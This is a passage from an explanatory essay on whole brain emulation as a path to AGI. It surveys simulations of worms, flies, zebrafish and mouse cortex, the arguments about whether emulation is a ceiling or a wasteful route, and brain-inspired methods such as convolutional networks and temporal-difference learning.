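| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and which genes are active | 10²⁶ | 10 million |
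| 9 | Where groups of proteins are inside the cell | 10³⁰ | 1 billion |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

The simple estimate describes a level 4 model, but it is well below the level 4 figure in the table because Sandberg and Bostrom update every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. Their inputs multiply to 10¹⁹, not the 10¹⁸ they print, though they intended only rough estimates. Schons gives about 10¹⁹ for a human brain made of the simplest neurons.

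In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants expected an emulation to need a level of detail between 4 and 6. Two thought a cruder model might be enough, and two thought elements of level 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first. Nobody has settled the question since. Level 6 requires more than a billion times as much computing power as the simple estimate, so anyone who claims computers are already fast enough to run a human brain is assuming that most of the brain's chemistry doesn't matter.

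All of these levels assume what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A computer emulator can reproduce another machine's logic without simulating its electric currents, because small variations in the currents do not change the ones and zeros. Turbulent fluids have no level at which the smaller details can be ignored. If brains are like this, a simulation that ignored the smallest details would go wrong, and whole brain emulation would be infeasible.

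Besides being fast enough, the computer has to hold the whole network in memory and deliver each spike to thousands of other neurons, which may be on different chips. A graphics processor (GPU) could do the arithmetic for a mouse brain of simple neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the simulation would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and a leading GPU has 288 gigabytes. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain would need 20,000 GPUs, which would spend most of their time moving data.

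### The data from a scan

The MICrONS project scanned one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, producing more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of image data. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure, since a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ cubes that are 10 nanometres on each side, and storing 2 bytes per cube takes 2 petabytes. The same calculation can be used to estimate the size of the raw images for other brains.

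| Tissue | Volume | Raw images at 10 nanometres |
|---|---|---|
| Whole worm, *C. elegans* | 0.002 to 0.006 mm³ | 4 to 12 terabytes |
| Fruit fly brain | 0.04 mm³ | 80 terabytes |
| Piece of mouse cortex | 1 mm³ | 2 petabytes |
| Mouse brain | about 500 mm³ | 1,000 petabytes |
| Human brain | about 1.2 million mm³ | 2.4 million petabytes |

One compression method shrinks electron microscope images up to 128-fold without spoiling the tracing, which would bring a scan of the human brain down to about 19,000 petabytes. Once software has traced the neurons, a simulation does not need the images. Sandberg and Bostrom's level 4 model takes up only 8 petabytes because it stores a few numbers per synapse instead of a detailed picture. The storage problem is therefore worst while researchers are still making the map. They could ease it by discarding the images of each block of tissue after tracing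 it, but then nobody could go back to the images to correct mistakes.

### Worms

*C. elegans* is difficult to model accurately, even though biologists published its first connectome in 1986 and an ordinary computer can simulate all 300 of its neurons. Biologists think few of these neurons fire spikes. The rest seem to signal with gradual changes in voltage, which an integrate-and-fire model describes poorly. The worm also bends and swings its head so much that its neurons are hard to track under a microscope. According to Schons, the best recordings of freely moving worms cover less than a third of their neurons.

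OpenWorm, a collaborative project that began in 2011, built a simulated worm with a nervous system and a body that can crawl. The simulated neurons drive the muscles but get no feedback from the body. BAAIWorm, which another team introduced in 2024, includes this feedback. It has 136 detailed neurons with 14 types of ion channel, connected to a body with 96 muscles. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it zigzags towards a chemical much as a real worm does.

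BAAIWorm's neural activity also closely matched recordings, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the team tuned the synapse strengths to reproduce recorded activity rather than measuring them. Removing the simulated synapses disrupted the movement, which at least suggests that the network helped produce it. BAAIWorm showed one realistic behaviour and some worm-like neural activity, but unlike a real worm, it does not learn which smells go with food.

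Another group trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using a wiring map. The best network could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Based on how much extra data improved the predictions, the group estimated that predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. These networks are not brain simulations, but the estimate suggests how much data researchers need if they don't use the wiring map.

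### Flies

The most successful brain simulation so far is of the fruit fly. FlyWire's connectome, published in 2024, covers about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses, and Shiu's team at Berkeley used it to simulate more than 127,000 of the neurons with integrate-and-fire equations. They gave every synapse the same basic strength and fitted it to one known reaction, so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart fired at about 80% of its maximum rate.

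With nothing else adjusted, the model then made predictions about how flies feed and groom their antennae. The team checked 164 of these against experiments on flies, including some that silenced or activated particular neurons, and 91% were correct. The model also predicted that a little-understood type of taste neuron would inhibit feeding, and experiments confirmed this. Shiu is one of Zanichelli's co-authors, so their favourable account of the model is not independent, but tuning is unlikely to explain the results because the model uses an entire brain's wiring and only one fitted number.

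The model reproduced two reflex-like circuits, but it is still not a virtual fly. Schons points out that it cannot fly, court or learn. It has no body, and since it had no mouthpart to extend, researchers could only infer that behaviour from the activity of its neurons. The simulated neurons are silent until researchers stimulate some of them, whereas a real brain is always active. The model also leaves out most chemical modulation and gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between cells.

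A second fly model combined a wiring map with machine learning. Lappalainen and colleagues took the connections of about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system from electron microscope data, then trained the unknown cell properties and synaptic strengths until the network could detect motion in video clips. Individual simulated neurons responded to the same directions of movement as their counterparts in real flies, although the team had not trained them to match recordings from those cells. This suggests that, in some circuits, knowing the wiring and the task may be enough to infer much of what the map leaves out. Applying this method to a whole brain would be harder because nobody can specify the task it performs.

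The most lifelike fly behaviour has come from a model that does not copy a fly's brain. Vaxenburg and colleagues built a detailed simulated body and trained an ordinary artificial neural network to control it, partly by having it imitate the paths of real flies. The simulated fly walks, makes rapid turns in the air, and flies along winding trenches without hitting the sides. If the only goal is a machine that moves like a fly, training a network is currently much quicker than copying the brain.

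### Zebrafish

The larval zebrafish may soon provide recordings and wiring from the same animal, which the worm and fly models lacked. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva for two hours while it reacted to moving patterns and flashes of light, and then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. They published the recordings in 2025 and expected to finish the wiring diagram, or connectome, in 2026. Modellers can then test directly how much of a vertebrate's brain activity they can predict from its wiring.

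A different team has already put a simplified model of the fish's visual circuits into a swimming robot, which held its position in moving water by sight alone. However, the team worked out the circuit from recordings of neural activity, and each unit in the model represents a population of neurons rather than a single neuron.

### Pieces of mammalian cortex

In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published the largest map of mammalian brain wiring that also includes recordings of neural activity. It covers the cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex mentioned above, which is about 0.2% of the mouse's brain and contains around 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before scanning the tissue, the researchers recorded about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos. Software found the synapses, but by January 2025 people had checked the axons of only about 1,700 neurons. The map provides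 data for simulations but is not itself a simulation.

The Allen Institute had simulated a similar piece of mouse cortex in 2020, with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. The researchers inferred the connections from many separate experiments, fed the model moving patterns, and found that its neurons responded to particular directions and orientations much as real ones do. The model also led to predictions about the wiring, and other experiments confirmed some of them. A later study compared the model with a type of measurement that nobody had used to build it. The results did not match, and the researchers had to change the connection strengths and add feedback from other areas.

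Blue Brain's most significant recent model is larger, representing 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. No one had a detailed wiring map of such tissue when the project started, so its researchers placed computer-generated neurons of 60 shapes in a virtual block, connected them where their branches came close, and removed connections until the density of synapses matched that of real tissue. They adjusted the ion channels so that individual cells fired as real ones do in the laboratory.

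The spontaneous activity of Blue Brain's model and its response to a simulated touch on the whiskers resembled those of a living cortex, but the simulated tissue did not perceive, decide or do anything. The main criticism, which Zanichelli and colleagues attribute to the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac, is that the wiring is only statistically realistic. Many other networks would fit the same averages. If memories and skills depend on exactly which neurons connect, such a network would lack them, however lifelike its activity.

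In late 2025 a Japanese and American team ran a larger simulation, of a whole mouse cortex with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Fugaku supercomputer. No one has a complete wiring map of a mouse cortex, so here too the modellers had to infer the connections. The simulation produced neural activity but no intelligent behaviour.

### Human-sized simulations

In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a simulation of 100 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, for one second of simulated time. The run took 50 days, so it was about 4.3 million times slower than real time. There was no map of a human brain's connections to copy, so he generated the wiring from general knowledge of brain anatomy. One second is also barely long enough for a person to have a thought, so the run could show only that a computer could simulate a network of this size and that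 the network would produce activity.

In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 GPUs. It took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. Schons calls it the closest thing yet to a true model of a human brain, but describes large shortcuts. The team extrapolated the wiring from one author's MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number. This model did not show intelligent behaviour either.

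The two runs could reach human size because they did not use a scan detailed enough to show synapses. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged at that detail is about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole, and researchers had fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons by the time of the 2025 report. The number of neurons in a simulation is therefore a bad measure of progress. Shiu's fly model is about 600,000 times smaller than the Fudan model, but it uses the connections of a real brain, and researchers could check its predictions neuron by neuron.

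Schons lists four things a brain emulation would need: a wiring diagram, some of the other cells and chemicals that influence neurons, accurate neural activity, and connections that change with experience. No existing model has all four. He thinks one could exist for an animal such as a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years, followed by a mouse in the 2030s and a human by the late 2040s. He calls these dates optimistic and says a human emulation could take up to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human emulation a few decades away, but one of the institute's scientists helped write the 2025 report, so the two estimates are hardly independent.

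In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom reached a similar date by extrapolating the price of computing. They thought human emulation should be possible before mid-century if a level 5 model was enough. Schons relies much more on how quickly researchers can collect biological data, which faster chips will not provide.

He also expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not have the memories or personality of any one person. Such an emulation might be more like a newborn than an adult, and would have to learn most of what it knows after being switched on. To learn, it would need the brain's learning rules, which no wiring map contains.

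## Why brain simulation is called the worst-case path

People can call brain simulation the worst-case path to AGI for two reasons. First, it sets a ceiling on how hard AGI can be, because if every cleverer idea fails, engineers can still copy the one general intelligence they know exists. Second, it is the most laborious choice, since anyone who doesn't know which features of the brain matter has to copy all of them. A human brain emulation is probably decades away, but that alone does not make it a bad route to AGI.

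Brain simulation is worth keeping open as a route because it puts an upper limit on how hard artificial general intelligence is to build, but the labour it requires is a reason not to make it the main route. These two arguments are compatible but rest on different evidence.

### The brain as a ceiling

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a careful version of the ceiling argument. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average person. In slightly shortened form, his argument is:

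1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. Things that might prevent it include nuclear war, lack of interest, and a deliberate decision to stop the research.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a system whose parts follow laws, as the parts of every other organ seem to. Someone who believes that a non-physical mind steers the brain could reject the premise that the brain is a machine. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is non-physical, but he sees little evidence that it affects behaviour in ways nobody could emulate. The physicist Roger Penrose accepts that the brain is mechanical but thinks it relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers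 replies that engineers could then build a device that uses the same processes. AI would still be possible in that case, but it would not be a brain running as software on an ordinary computer.

The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block object to the third premise, arguing that an emulation might behave exactly like a person without having a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, which is reasonable here because most definitions of AGI describe what a system can do.

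The second premise, that we will be able to emulate the brain before long, is the most doubtful. Chalmers supports it partly by arguing that a computer can simulate physical processes to any degree of accuracy, so a detailed enough simulation could reproduce any machine. This shows at most that emulation is possible in principle. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that a task can be computable without being feasible. For example, an emulation that had to track individual molecules would be far beyond any existing computer. Emulation would still set an upper limit on the difficulty of AGI, but the limit would be too high to be very informative. Chalmers also points to steady progress in understanding and simulating biological systems, which better supports "before long" but assumes that the progress will continue.

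Sandberg and Bostrom also find emulation attractive for a practical reason, which is that it "appears to have a well-defined goal", whereas AI researchers have no clear measure of how far they are from success. They also think an emulation team could manage with little understanding of the brain as a whole, but would need a database of its parts and the rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. For example, if rhythmic firing across many neurons turns out to be important for thought, an accurate model of the neurons would produce the rhythm without anyone having programmed it.

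*Everything and More*, a paper in the Journal of Philosophy, explains why emulation can seem to need no conceptual breakthrough, then raises a problem. Sandberg and Bostrom define an emulation as a model that has all the relevant properties of the brain, but nobody knows which properties are relevant. If the wiring is enough, researchers can measure their progress by how much of it they have mapped, but if the chemistry matters too, they can finish the map and still not know how far they have to go.

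Much of the doubt raised in the paper is about whether a copy would have feelings or be the same person as the original, and AGI requires neither. But researchers would still need to know which properties of the brain to copy to reproduce its intelligence. In the worm experiments, signals often did not flow as expected from the wiring map, which suggests that copying the wiring alone is not enough.

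### Does the brain's existence prove anything?

People often shorten the ceiling argument to an existence proof: human general intelligence exists, so artificial general intelligence must be possible. Critics reply that a thing's existence doesn't show that it could have come about in any other way, let alone that software could reproduce it. They point out that software cannot even reproduce the motion of a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, because a tiny error in the starting position grows until the simulated and real pendulums move quite differently.

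The existence of brains shows that general intelligence is physically possible, and that a machine can have it while fitting inside a skull and using about 20 watts. But critics of the short version of the argument are right that this does not establish that a computer can simulate a brain at a manageable level of detail. The argument needs Chalmers's other premises to show that software can have general intelligence too.

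The double pendulum is a limited objection to brain simulation as a route to AGI, because AGI doesn't require predicting what a particular person would think. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that brains are probably chaotic, since even three connected neurons can be, and that no simulation could therefore match a particular brain exactly for long. But people can think despite the random noise in their brains. If a model's errors are smaller than that noise, the model will behave in a way the original brain might have behaved, just as a simulated double pendulum still swings like a double pendulum.

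The objection would succeed if small errors stopped an emulation from thinking, rather than slightly changing its thoughts. Sandberg and Bostrom assume scale separation, meaning that a model can safely leave out the smallest details. If they are right, small errors would not stop the emulation from thinking, but nobody has been able to test the assumption on a whole brain.

Chalmers also offers an existence proof that would hold even if brain emulation turned out to be impossible. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The argument's weakness is that evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated for anyone to repeat.

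Even a successful emulation might not lead to more than human intelligence. Chalmers notes that emulation is not obviously an "extendible" method, because beyond a certain point, copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent. A programmer who builds AI with a learning algorithm, by contrast, can try to improve the algorithm. The worst-case argument therefore applies only to reaching roughly human ability, which is enough for AGI on most definitions.

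### Copying everything

The main argument against leading with emulation is that it would waste work. In *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, the writer Tim Tyler calls the brain an "extremely poor quality component", produced by mutation and natural selection without regard for maintenance. He thinks that duplicating it would take enormous effort, and that other kinds of intelligent machine will arrive long before anyone finishes. He doesn't object to studying the brain for clues, but he disputes the idea that scanning a brain and running the copy will probably be how people first build an intelligent machine.

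Unlike a computer component, a neuron has to grow from an embryo, feed itself, repair its parts and survive on very little energy. Some of its chemistry exists only for these purposes, some carries signals, and some does both. A team that simulates a brain without knowing which chemistry carries signals has to include all of it or guess what to leave out.

Evolution also makes use of side effects. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes illustrates this in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* with an electronics experiment. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip. The circuit did its task with 37 logic gates, which seemed too few. It behaved differently on supposedly identical chips, and it appeared to depend on electrical interference between components as well as their official connections. An engineer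 who copied only the circuit diagram would have missed part of how it worked. Byrnes expects neurons to have dozens of such side effects, some of which the brain uses.

AGI designers can ignore some of the problems that evolution had to solve. Byrnes guesses that a computer could use about 10,000 times as much energy as a brain before its electricity cost as much as a worker on his local minimum wage. For a 20-watt brain, that would be 200 kilowatts, or $20 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Computers also have the fast signals and large short-term memory that Shashua described, but an emulation would lose much of that advantage by imitating slow cells. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) estimates that one human emulation would cost between $20,000 and $80,000 an hour to run. The estimate is rough, and its author relied heavily on the AI model Claude for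 the calculations, but it is at least 1,000 times the $20 an hour that Byrnes's guess implies.

Supporters of emulation answer the complaint about labour by saying that copying a brain saves the work of understanding it. The economist Robin Hanson compares a brain emulation to the software that lets a new computer run programs written for an old one. The programmer has to reproduce the old processor but doesn't need to understand the programs. Tyler thinks the comparison fails because a processor is usually simple compared with the programs that run on it, and the two are separate. He argues that much of a brain's complexity is in its small parts, and that there is no clear division between program and machine.

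He seems to be right about the small parts, given how much trouble modellers have had with ion channels and synapses. He also argues that much of the brain's complexity comes from its environment. This is less of a problem for emulation, because a scan of an adult brain would include much of what it had learned from that environment. Tyler himself lists this existing training among the advantages of emulation.

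Tyler's argument about money is also only partly convincing. He says a technology that doesn't work has no applications, so nobody will pay to develop it. But Sandberg and Bostrom expected partial results to be useful for pattern recognition and brain-computer interfaces, and Schons hopes researchers will be able to run some mental health experiments on a simulated brain first. These are good reasons to fund brain simulation, although they have little to do with AGI. Tyler is more convincing about the finished product. An emulation would be a mind of human size, and he thinks the organisations best able to pay for machine intelligence, such as search engine companies and hedge funds, want something much bigger.

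### What aviators learned from birds

The usual comparison is with flight. io9's *How will we build an artificial human brain?*, an article from about 2012, reports that Ben Goertzel thought other approaches overcomplicated the problem, since nobody had to reverse-engineer a bird to fly. He wanted to find the algorithms of intelligence directly, build a "baby-like" AI and teach it in a virtual world. Tyler extends the comparison, noting that nobody built the Hoover Dam by copying beavers, and that solar panels and submarines bear little resemblance to leaves and fish.

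It is easy to list inventions that don't closely copy nature because there are so many inventions to choose from. But close copying has sometimes worked very well. Schons points out that many drugs and materials come from ingredients found in living things. When a molecule's effect depends on its exact shape, copying it may be the quickest way to get the effect. It is unclear whether intelligence also depends on such exact details or, like flight, can be achieved without copying nature closely.

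Engineers working on flight did look to birds. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal studied birds' wings, measured the lift of curved surfaces, and published a book in 1889 on bird flight as the basis of aviation before he built his gliders. Wilbur Wright wrote in 1900 that buzzards seemed to regain their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the Wright brothers controlled their own aircraft by twisting its wings. But many years later, Orville said he could not think of anything they had learned first from birds. He said the brothers worked out a principle and then watched birds to see whether the birds used it too.

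Whichever brother was right, neither copied a bird. They got their wing shapes by testing small models in a wind tunnel, because they had come to doubt the published figures for lift. Birds gave early aviators some ideas and a way to check them, but much of the remaining work was measurement. This history supports Tyler's case against emulation, but it also supports studying the brain. AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* makes the similar point that understanding how birds fly could have helped someone build a much simpler fixed-wing aeroplane.

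The comparison with flight is weakest on what to measure. Aviators knew they needed lift and control, and they could test a wing for lift without building the rest of the bird. Nobody has found an equivalent quantity for intelligence. Researchers who don't know which features of the brain produce intelligence therefore have a reason to copy them all. io9 reports roughly this argument for emulation, which starts from a "tried-and-true working model".

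The case for brain simulation was stronger when no other approach worked. Schons, who supports emulation research, compares language models to aeroplanes because they can finish a sentence as a person would, using an architecture unlike the brain's. He compares the best simulation of a fly to a model of a bird flapping its wings in a constant wind. Goertzel had to argue from the history of engineering, but today's critics of emulation can point to AI systems that do a great deal without copying a brain.

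### Half an understanding might be enough

Even if AGI has to resemble the brain, a complete copy might not come first. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, argues that researchers trying to emulate a brain would come to understand its learning algorithms. Before the emulation was ready, somebody would probably use that understanding to write a different program that learned as a brain does. AISafety.info compares this to an inventor who has a mostly working mechanical bird and could turn it into an aeroplane.

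This ordering argument holds only if emulating a brain requires learning a good deal about how it works, and if that knowledge would be enough to build AGI well before it was enough to emulate a brain.

To support the second claim, Byrnes argues that what a circuit does can be far simpler than how it does it. About thirty neurons in the stomach system of lobsters and crabs produce a rhythm, which a programmer could do in a single line of code. Biologists know how these neurons connect and have studied them for decades. Yet they cannot fully explain how the rhythm arises, according to a book that Byrnes quotes without having checked its sources.

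Byrnes's *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023) is mainly about the first claim. ("Uploading" means emulating a person's brain.) When a mother suckles her young, certain neurons fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. Researchers took decades to explain how these neurons synchronise. In the working model they produced in 2008, the neurons send out chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. The researchers knew what behaviour they were trying to reproduce, but a team copying a brain without understanding it often would not. When its model failed, the team would have trouble telling which missing detail was to blame.

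In another of his examples, an animal that feels sick a few hours after eating something new learns to avoid that food. The taste sets off chemical changes in some neurons that begin 15 to 30 minutes later and can last for eight hours. Researchers who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depended only on the last few seconds would collect data that made no sense.

These examples are good evidence that emulation requires understanding, but weaker evidence that the understanding would quickly produce AGI. A rhythm is easy to specify, but nobody can yet specify reasoning in the same way. The oxytocin neurons are in the hypothalamus, and Byrnes is much less confident that simple explanations exist for that part of the brain than for the neocortex, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning machine. He calls his belief that people already vaguely understand the neocortex a "not-terribly-justified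 gut feeling" and acknowledges that many neuroscientists expect the work to take centuries.

Another argument for expecting AGI before brain emulation does not depend on understanding the brain, and it would hold even if AGI owed nothing to neuroscience. Some of the work on emulation takes time however clever the researchers are. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that if AGI arrived tomorrow and took over the research, a human emulation would still take about a year or more. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature, and the team would have to scan and test at least one mouse brain before risking a human one.

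### Replies to the ordering argument

Robin Hanson disagrees. In a passage of his book *The Age of Em* that Byrnes quotes, he argues that processing signals is the brain's main function, so evolution should have kept the parts that carry signals fairly well insulated from everything else in the cell. If so, modellers can find those parts, work out what each type of cell does with its inputs, and ignore the rest. He points out that this has worked for artificial ears and eyes. According to AISafety.info, as of 2024 he still expected emulations to arrive before other forms of cheap AGI.

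Artificial ears are fairly weak evidence, because they send their signals to a living brain that can learn to make sense of them. An emulation has no living brain to compensate for its mistakes. Hanson is also very cautious about timing, expecting people to understand individual brain cells in enough detail "within a millennium at the most", which leaves plenty of time for another route to succeed first.

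Randal Koene, who coined the term "whole brain emulation", now partly agrees with Byrnes. He used to emphasise that researchers only needed to know the underlying mechanisms and could scan the rest. He now considers this a bit naive, because it assumes they have collected the right data and chosen the right model. To check a model of a hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, they would need to know a lot about how a human hippocampus works. But he still thinks they could emulate a particular person without understanding everything about that person, since the scan would supply the individual details.

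Koene's position supports the claim that emulation requires understanding, but that understanding might not be enough to build AGI, since knowing how to test a hippocampus may be far from knowing how to design a mind. Sandberg and Bostrom had already accepted that emulation needs "some functional understanding", though they expected it to fall far short of a full explanation of thought. The remaining disagreement is about how much understanding emulation and AGI each need, which nobody can measure yet.

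Others think emulation could be a shortcut to other kinds of AGI. The Lifeboat Foundation's *How Could WBE+AGI be Easier than AGI Alone?* describes a hypothetical team that emulates a brain by "blind replication", copying its parts without understanding the whole. The emulated person could then work on AGI much faster than anyone with a biological brain. The essay acknowledges that people who don't understand a system cannot predict the effects of changing it, but suggests that the emulated person could try each change on a copy first. Chalmers likewise thinks that emulated brains on fast hardware, or in large groups, might speed up the development of AI beyond human level.

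This would be a strong reason to pursue emulation if emulation came first, but it does not show that emulation will come first. The speed is also in doubt, since *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that an emulation would run at most about five times as fast as a person.

The dispute makes only a limited difference to the next few years of research because, as Byrnes points out, both sides want to start by mapping a human connectome. He thinks this will be the slow and expensive part.

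### The earliest of several routes

The first AGI will arrive by whichever route finishes first. In symbols,

T_first = min(T_emulation, T₁, T₂, T₃)

where each T is the date at which one route would succeed. Chalmers lists four possible routes: emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning, and writing the program directly. In 2010 he doubted that direct programming would succeed but did not rule out any of the others.

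As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that emulation has a 10% chance of producing AGI by some year, that three other routes have a 20% chance each, and that all four are independent. The chance that every route fails is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 46%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 54%. Without emulation, it would be about 49%. AGI is more likely than not in this example, even though each route will probably fail.

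If emulation has a 10% chance of success by a certain year, then AGI has at least a 10% chance by that year, even if every other route fails. The chance that emulation is the only route to have succeeded by then is smaller, about 5%.

Routes to AI share computer chips, funding and researchers, and may share obstacles nobody has noticed, so their chances of success are not independent. Chalmers observes that every path to AI has proved surprisingly hard, and that pioneers of one method after another made optimistic predictions that failed, which is some evidence of a common cause. Even if the chances stay at 10% and 20%, the total changes considerably with how the routes depend on each other.

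| How the routes are related | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| No two routes can both succeed by that year | 70% |
| All four are independent | 54% |
| Emulation succeeds only if a brain-inspired route has also succeeded | 49% |
| There is a 50% chance of a shared obstacle that blocks all four | 41% |
| The routes overlap completely, so the other three succeed together and emulation only alongside them | 20% |

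In the fourth row, each route's chance doubles if the obstacle turns out not to exist, which keeps its overall chance the same. The total is then half of 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 41%. Positive correlation generally makes extra routes less valuable, because they tend to fail together. The best backup is a route that could still succeed when the others fail. Emulation may be one, since it does not require anyone to discover the principles of intelligence, but the ordering argument contradicts this.

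A low chance of success does not by itself make a route a bad investment. If the four routes are independent, and emulation has a 10% chance of success and the others 20% each, raising emulation's chance to 15% adds 2.6 percentage points to the chance that at least one succeeds. Raising one of the others to 25% adds only slightly more, 2.9 points. To show that money should go elsewhere, a critic has to argue that a five-point increase would cost much more for emulation. The labour involved in copying everything is a good reason to think so.

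The third row of the table covers the case where Byrnes is right and a brain-inspired AGI always comes before a full copy. Emulation then adds nothing to the total, no matter how much its own chances improve. Funding it could still make AGI arrive sooner, but only through what researchers learned about the brain while trying to copy it.

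## Borrowing the brain's methods without copying the brain

Researchers may well understand parts of the brain long before they can emulate all of it. They could then write programs that compute what those parts compute, rather than go on to emulate the whole brain. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) makes the best-known case for this route. They assume that there are a vast number of possible designs for general AI and that very few would work. The brain is the only design known to work, so they think it should guide the search.

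Hassabis and colleagues want to borrow the brain's goals and algorithms and care much less about its mechanisms, which is how they distinguish their approach from Blue Brain's. These are the three levels at which the neuroscientist David Marr said a system can be understood, and he illustrated them with a cash register. Its goal is to add numbers, its algorithm is to add digit by digit and carry, and its mechanism is the cogs or transistors that do this. The group also extends Hassabis's 2012 idea of using neuroscience to check existing algorithms. If an algorithm performs poorly but turns out to be central to how the brain works, engineers have a reason to keep trying to improve it.

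The search argument depends on working designs being clustered around the brain, and a single example can't show that they are. For illustration, suppose that ten of a million possible designs work. An engineer who picks at random succeeds once in 100,000 attempts on average. If studying the brain narrows the choice to 10,000 designs, two of which work, the success rate rises to one in 5,000. But if working designs are no more common near the brain than elsewhere, narrowing the choice doesn't improve the odds. In practice, engineers modify whatever worked last time instead of picking at random, and training automates much of the search.

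### From a cat's visual cortex to image recognition

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some of the neurons, which they named simple cells, fired when a bar or edge at a particular angle appeared in a particular place. Others, called complex cells, also responded to a particular angle but kept firing when the bar moved a little. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell combines the outputs of several simple cells that respond to the same angle.

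By 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima had turned this idea into a program, the neocognitron, with alternating layers of simple and complex units. Each pair of layers responded to more elaborate shapes over a larger area than the last. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues taught a similar network to read handwritten digits using backpropagation, a method that works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Networks of this kind are now known as convolutional networks. The simple-cell step is

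y(i, j) = f(Σ w(a, b)·x(i + a, j + b) + c)

Here x is the brightness of the image at each point, w is a small grid of weights, c is a bias, and the sum runs over the grid. The program slides the same grid across the whole image, so a grid that learns to detect edges in one corner detects them everywhere. A pooling step then keeps only the largest y in each small neighbourhood. The result, like a complex cell's response, changes little when an edge moves slightly.

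A 5-by-5 grid fits into a 28-by-28 image in 576 positions, and the network uses the same 25 weights and one bias for all of them. Connecting every pixel to each of 576 units would take 451,584 weights.

Neuroscience supplied the structure of convolutional networks, but not everything that made them work. These networks reuse one set of weights across an image, which neurons in different parts of the cortex cannot do because each has its own synapses. Backpropagation is not obviously biological either, and Leadholm, Clay and colleagues note in *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) that attempts to explain how a brain could do it conflict with several facts of neurobiology. The convolutional structure is also optional, since vision transformers, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, drop most of it and do as well or better after training on enough images.

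### Dopamine and the error in a prediction

Temporal-difference learning, one of the main methods of reinforcement learning, owes more to animal behaviour than to brain cells. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food can also learn to respond to a tone that predicts the light. This is awkward for any theory in which only the food itself can teach. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto worked on the problem in the early 1980s, and the method that came out of this work lets a change in the prediction do the teaching:

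δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

V(s) is the reward the learner predicts from situation s onwards, s′ is the next situation, and r is any reward received on the way. The discount γ makes distant rewards count for less, and α sets the speed of learning. The prediction error δ is positive when things turn out better than predicted.

Suppose a tone always comes before a light, and the light before a squirt of juice worth 1. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.5, and start every prediction at 0. On the first trial, the juice gives an error of 1, so V(light) rises to 0.5. On the second trial, when the light arrives, the error is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so V(tone) rises to 0.25 before the juice arrives. After many trials, both predictions approach 1 and the juice no longer causes an error. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

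Wolfram Schultz found much the same pattern in monkeys. Neurons that release dopamine fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. After training, they fired at the cue instead, and they briefly stopped firing when the expected juice did not come. In a 1997 paper, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague interpreted this signal as a prediction error.

By then the algorithm was well established. Sutton had published a full account of it in 1988, and Gerald Tesauro had used it to build a strong backgammon program. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022) cites the 1997 paper among the inspirations for reinforcement learning, but that paper came nine years after Sutton's account, so it was a confirmation. Psychology influenced the algorithm, which then influenced neuroscience.

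That is still a useful check for Hassabis and colleagues, but it is less secure than it once looked. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued from experiments on mice that dopamine better fits a different rule, in which the animal looks back from a reward to work out what caused it. If they are right, temporal-difference learning will still work in machines, but evidence from the brain will give less reason for confidence in it.

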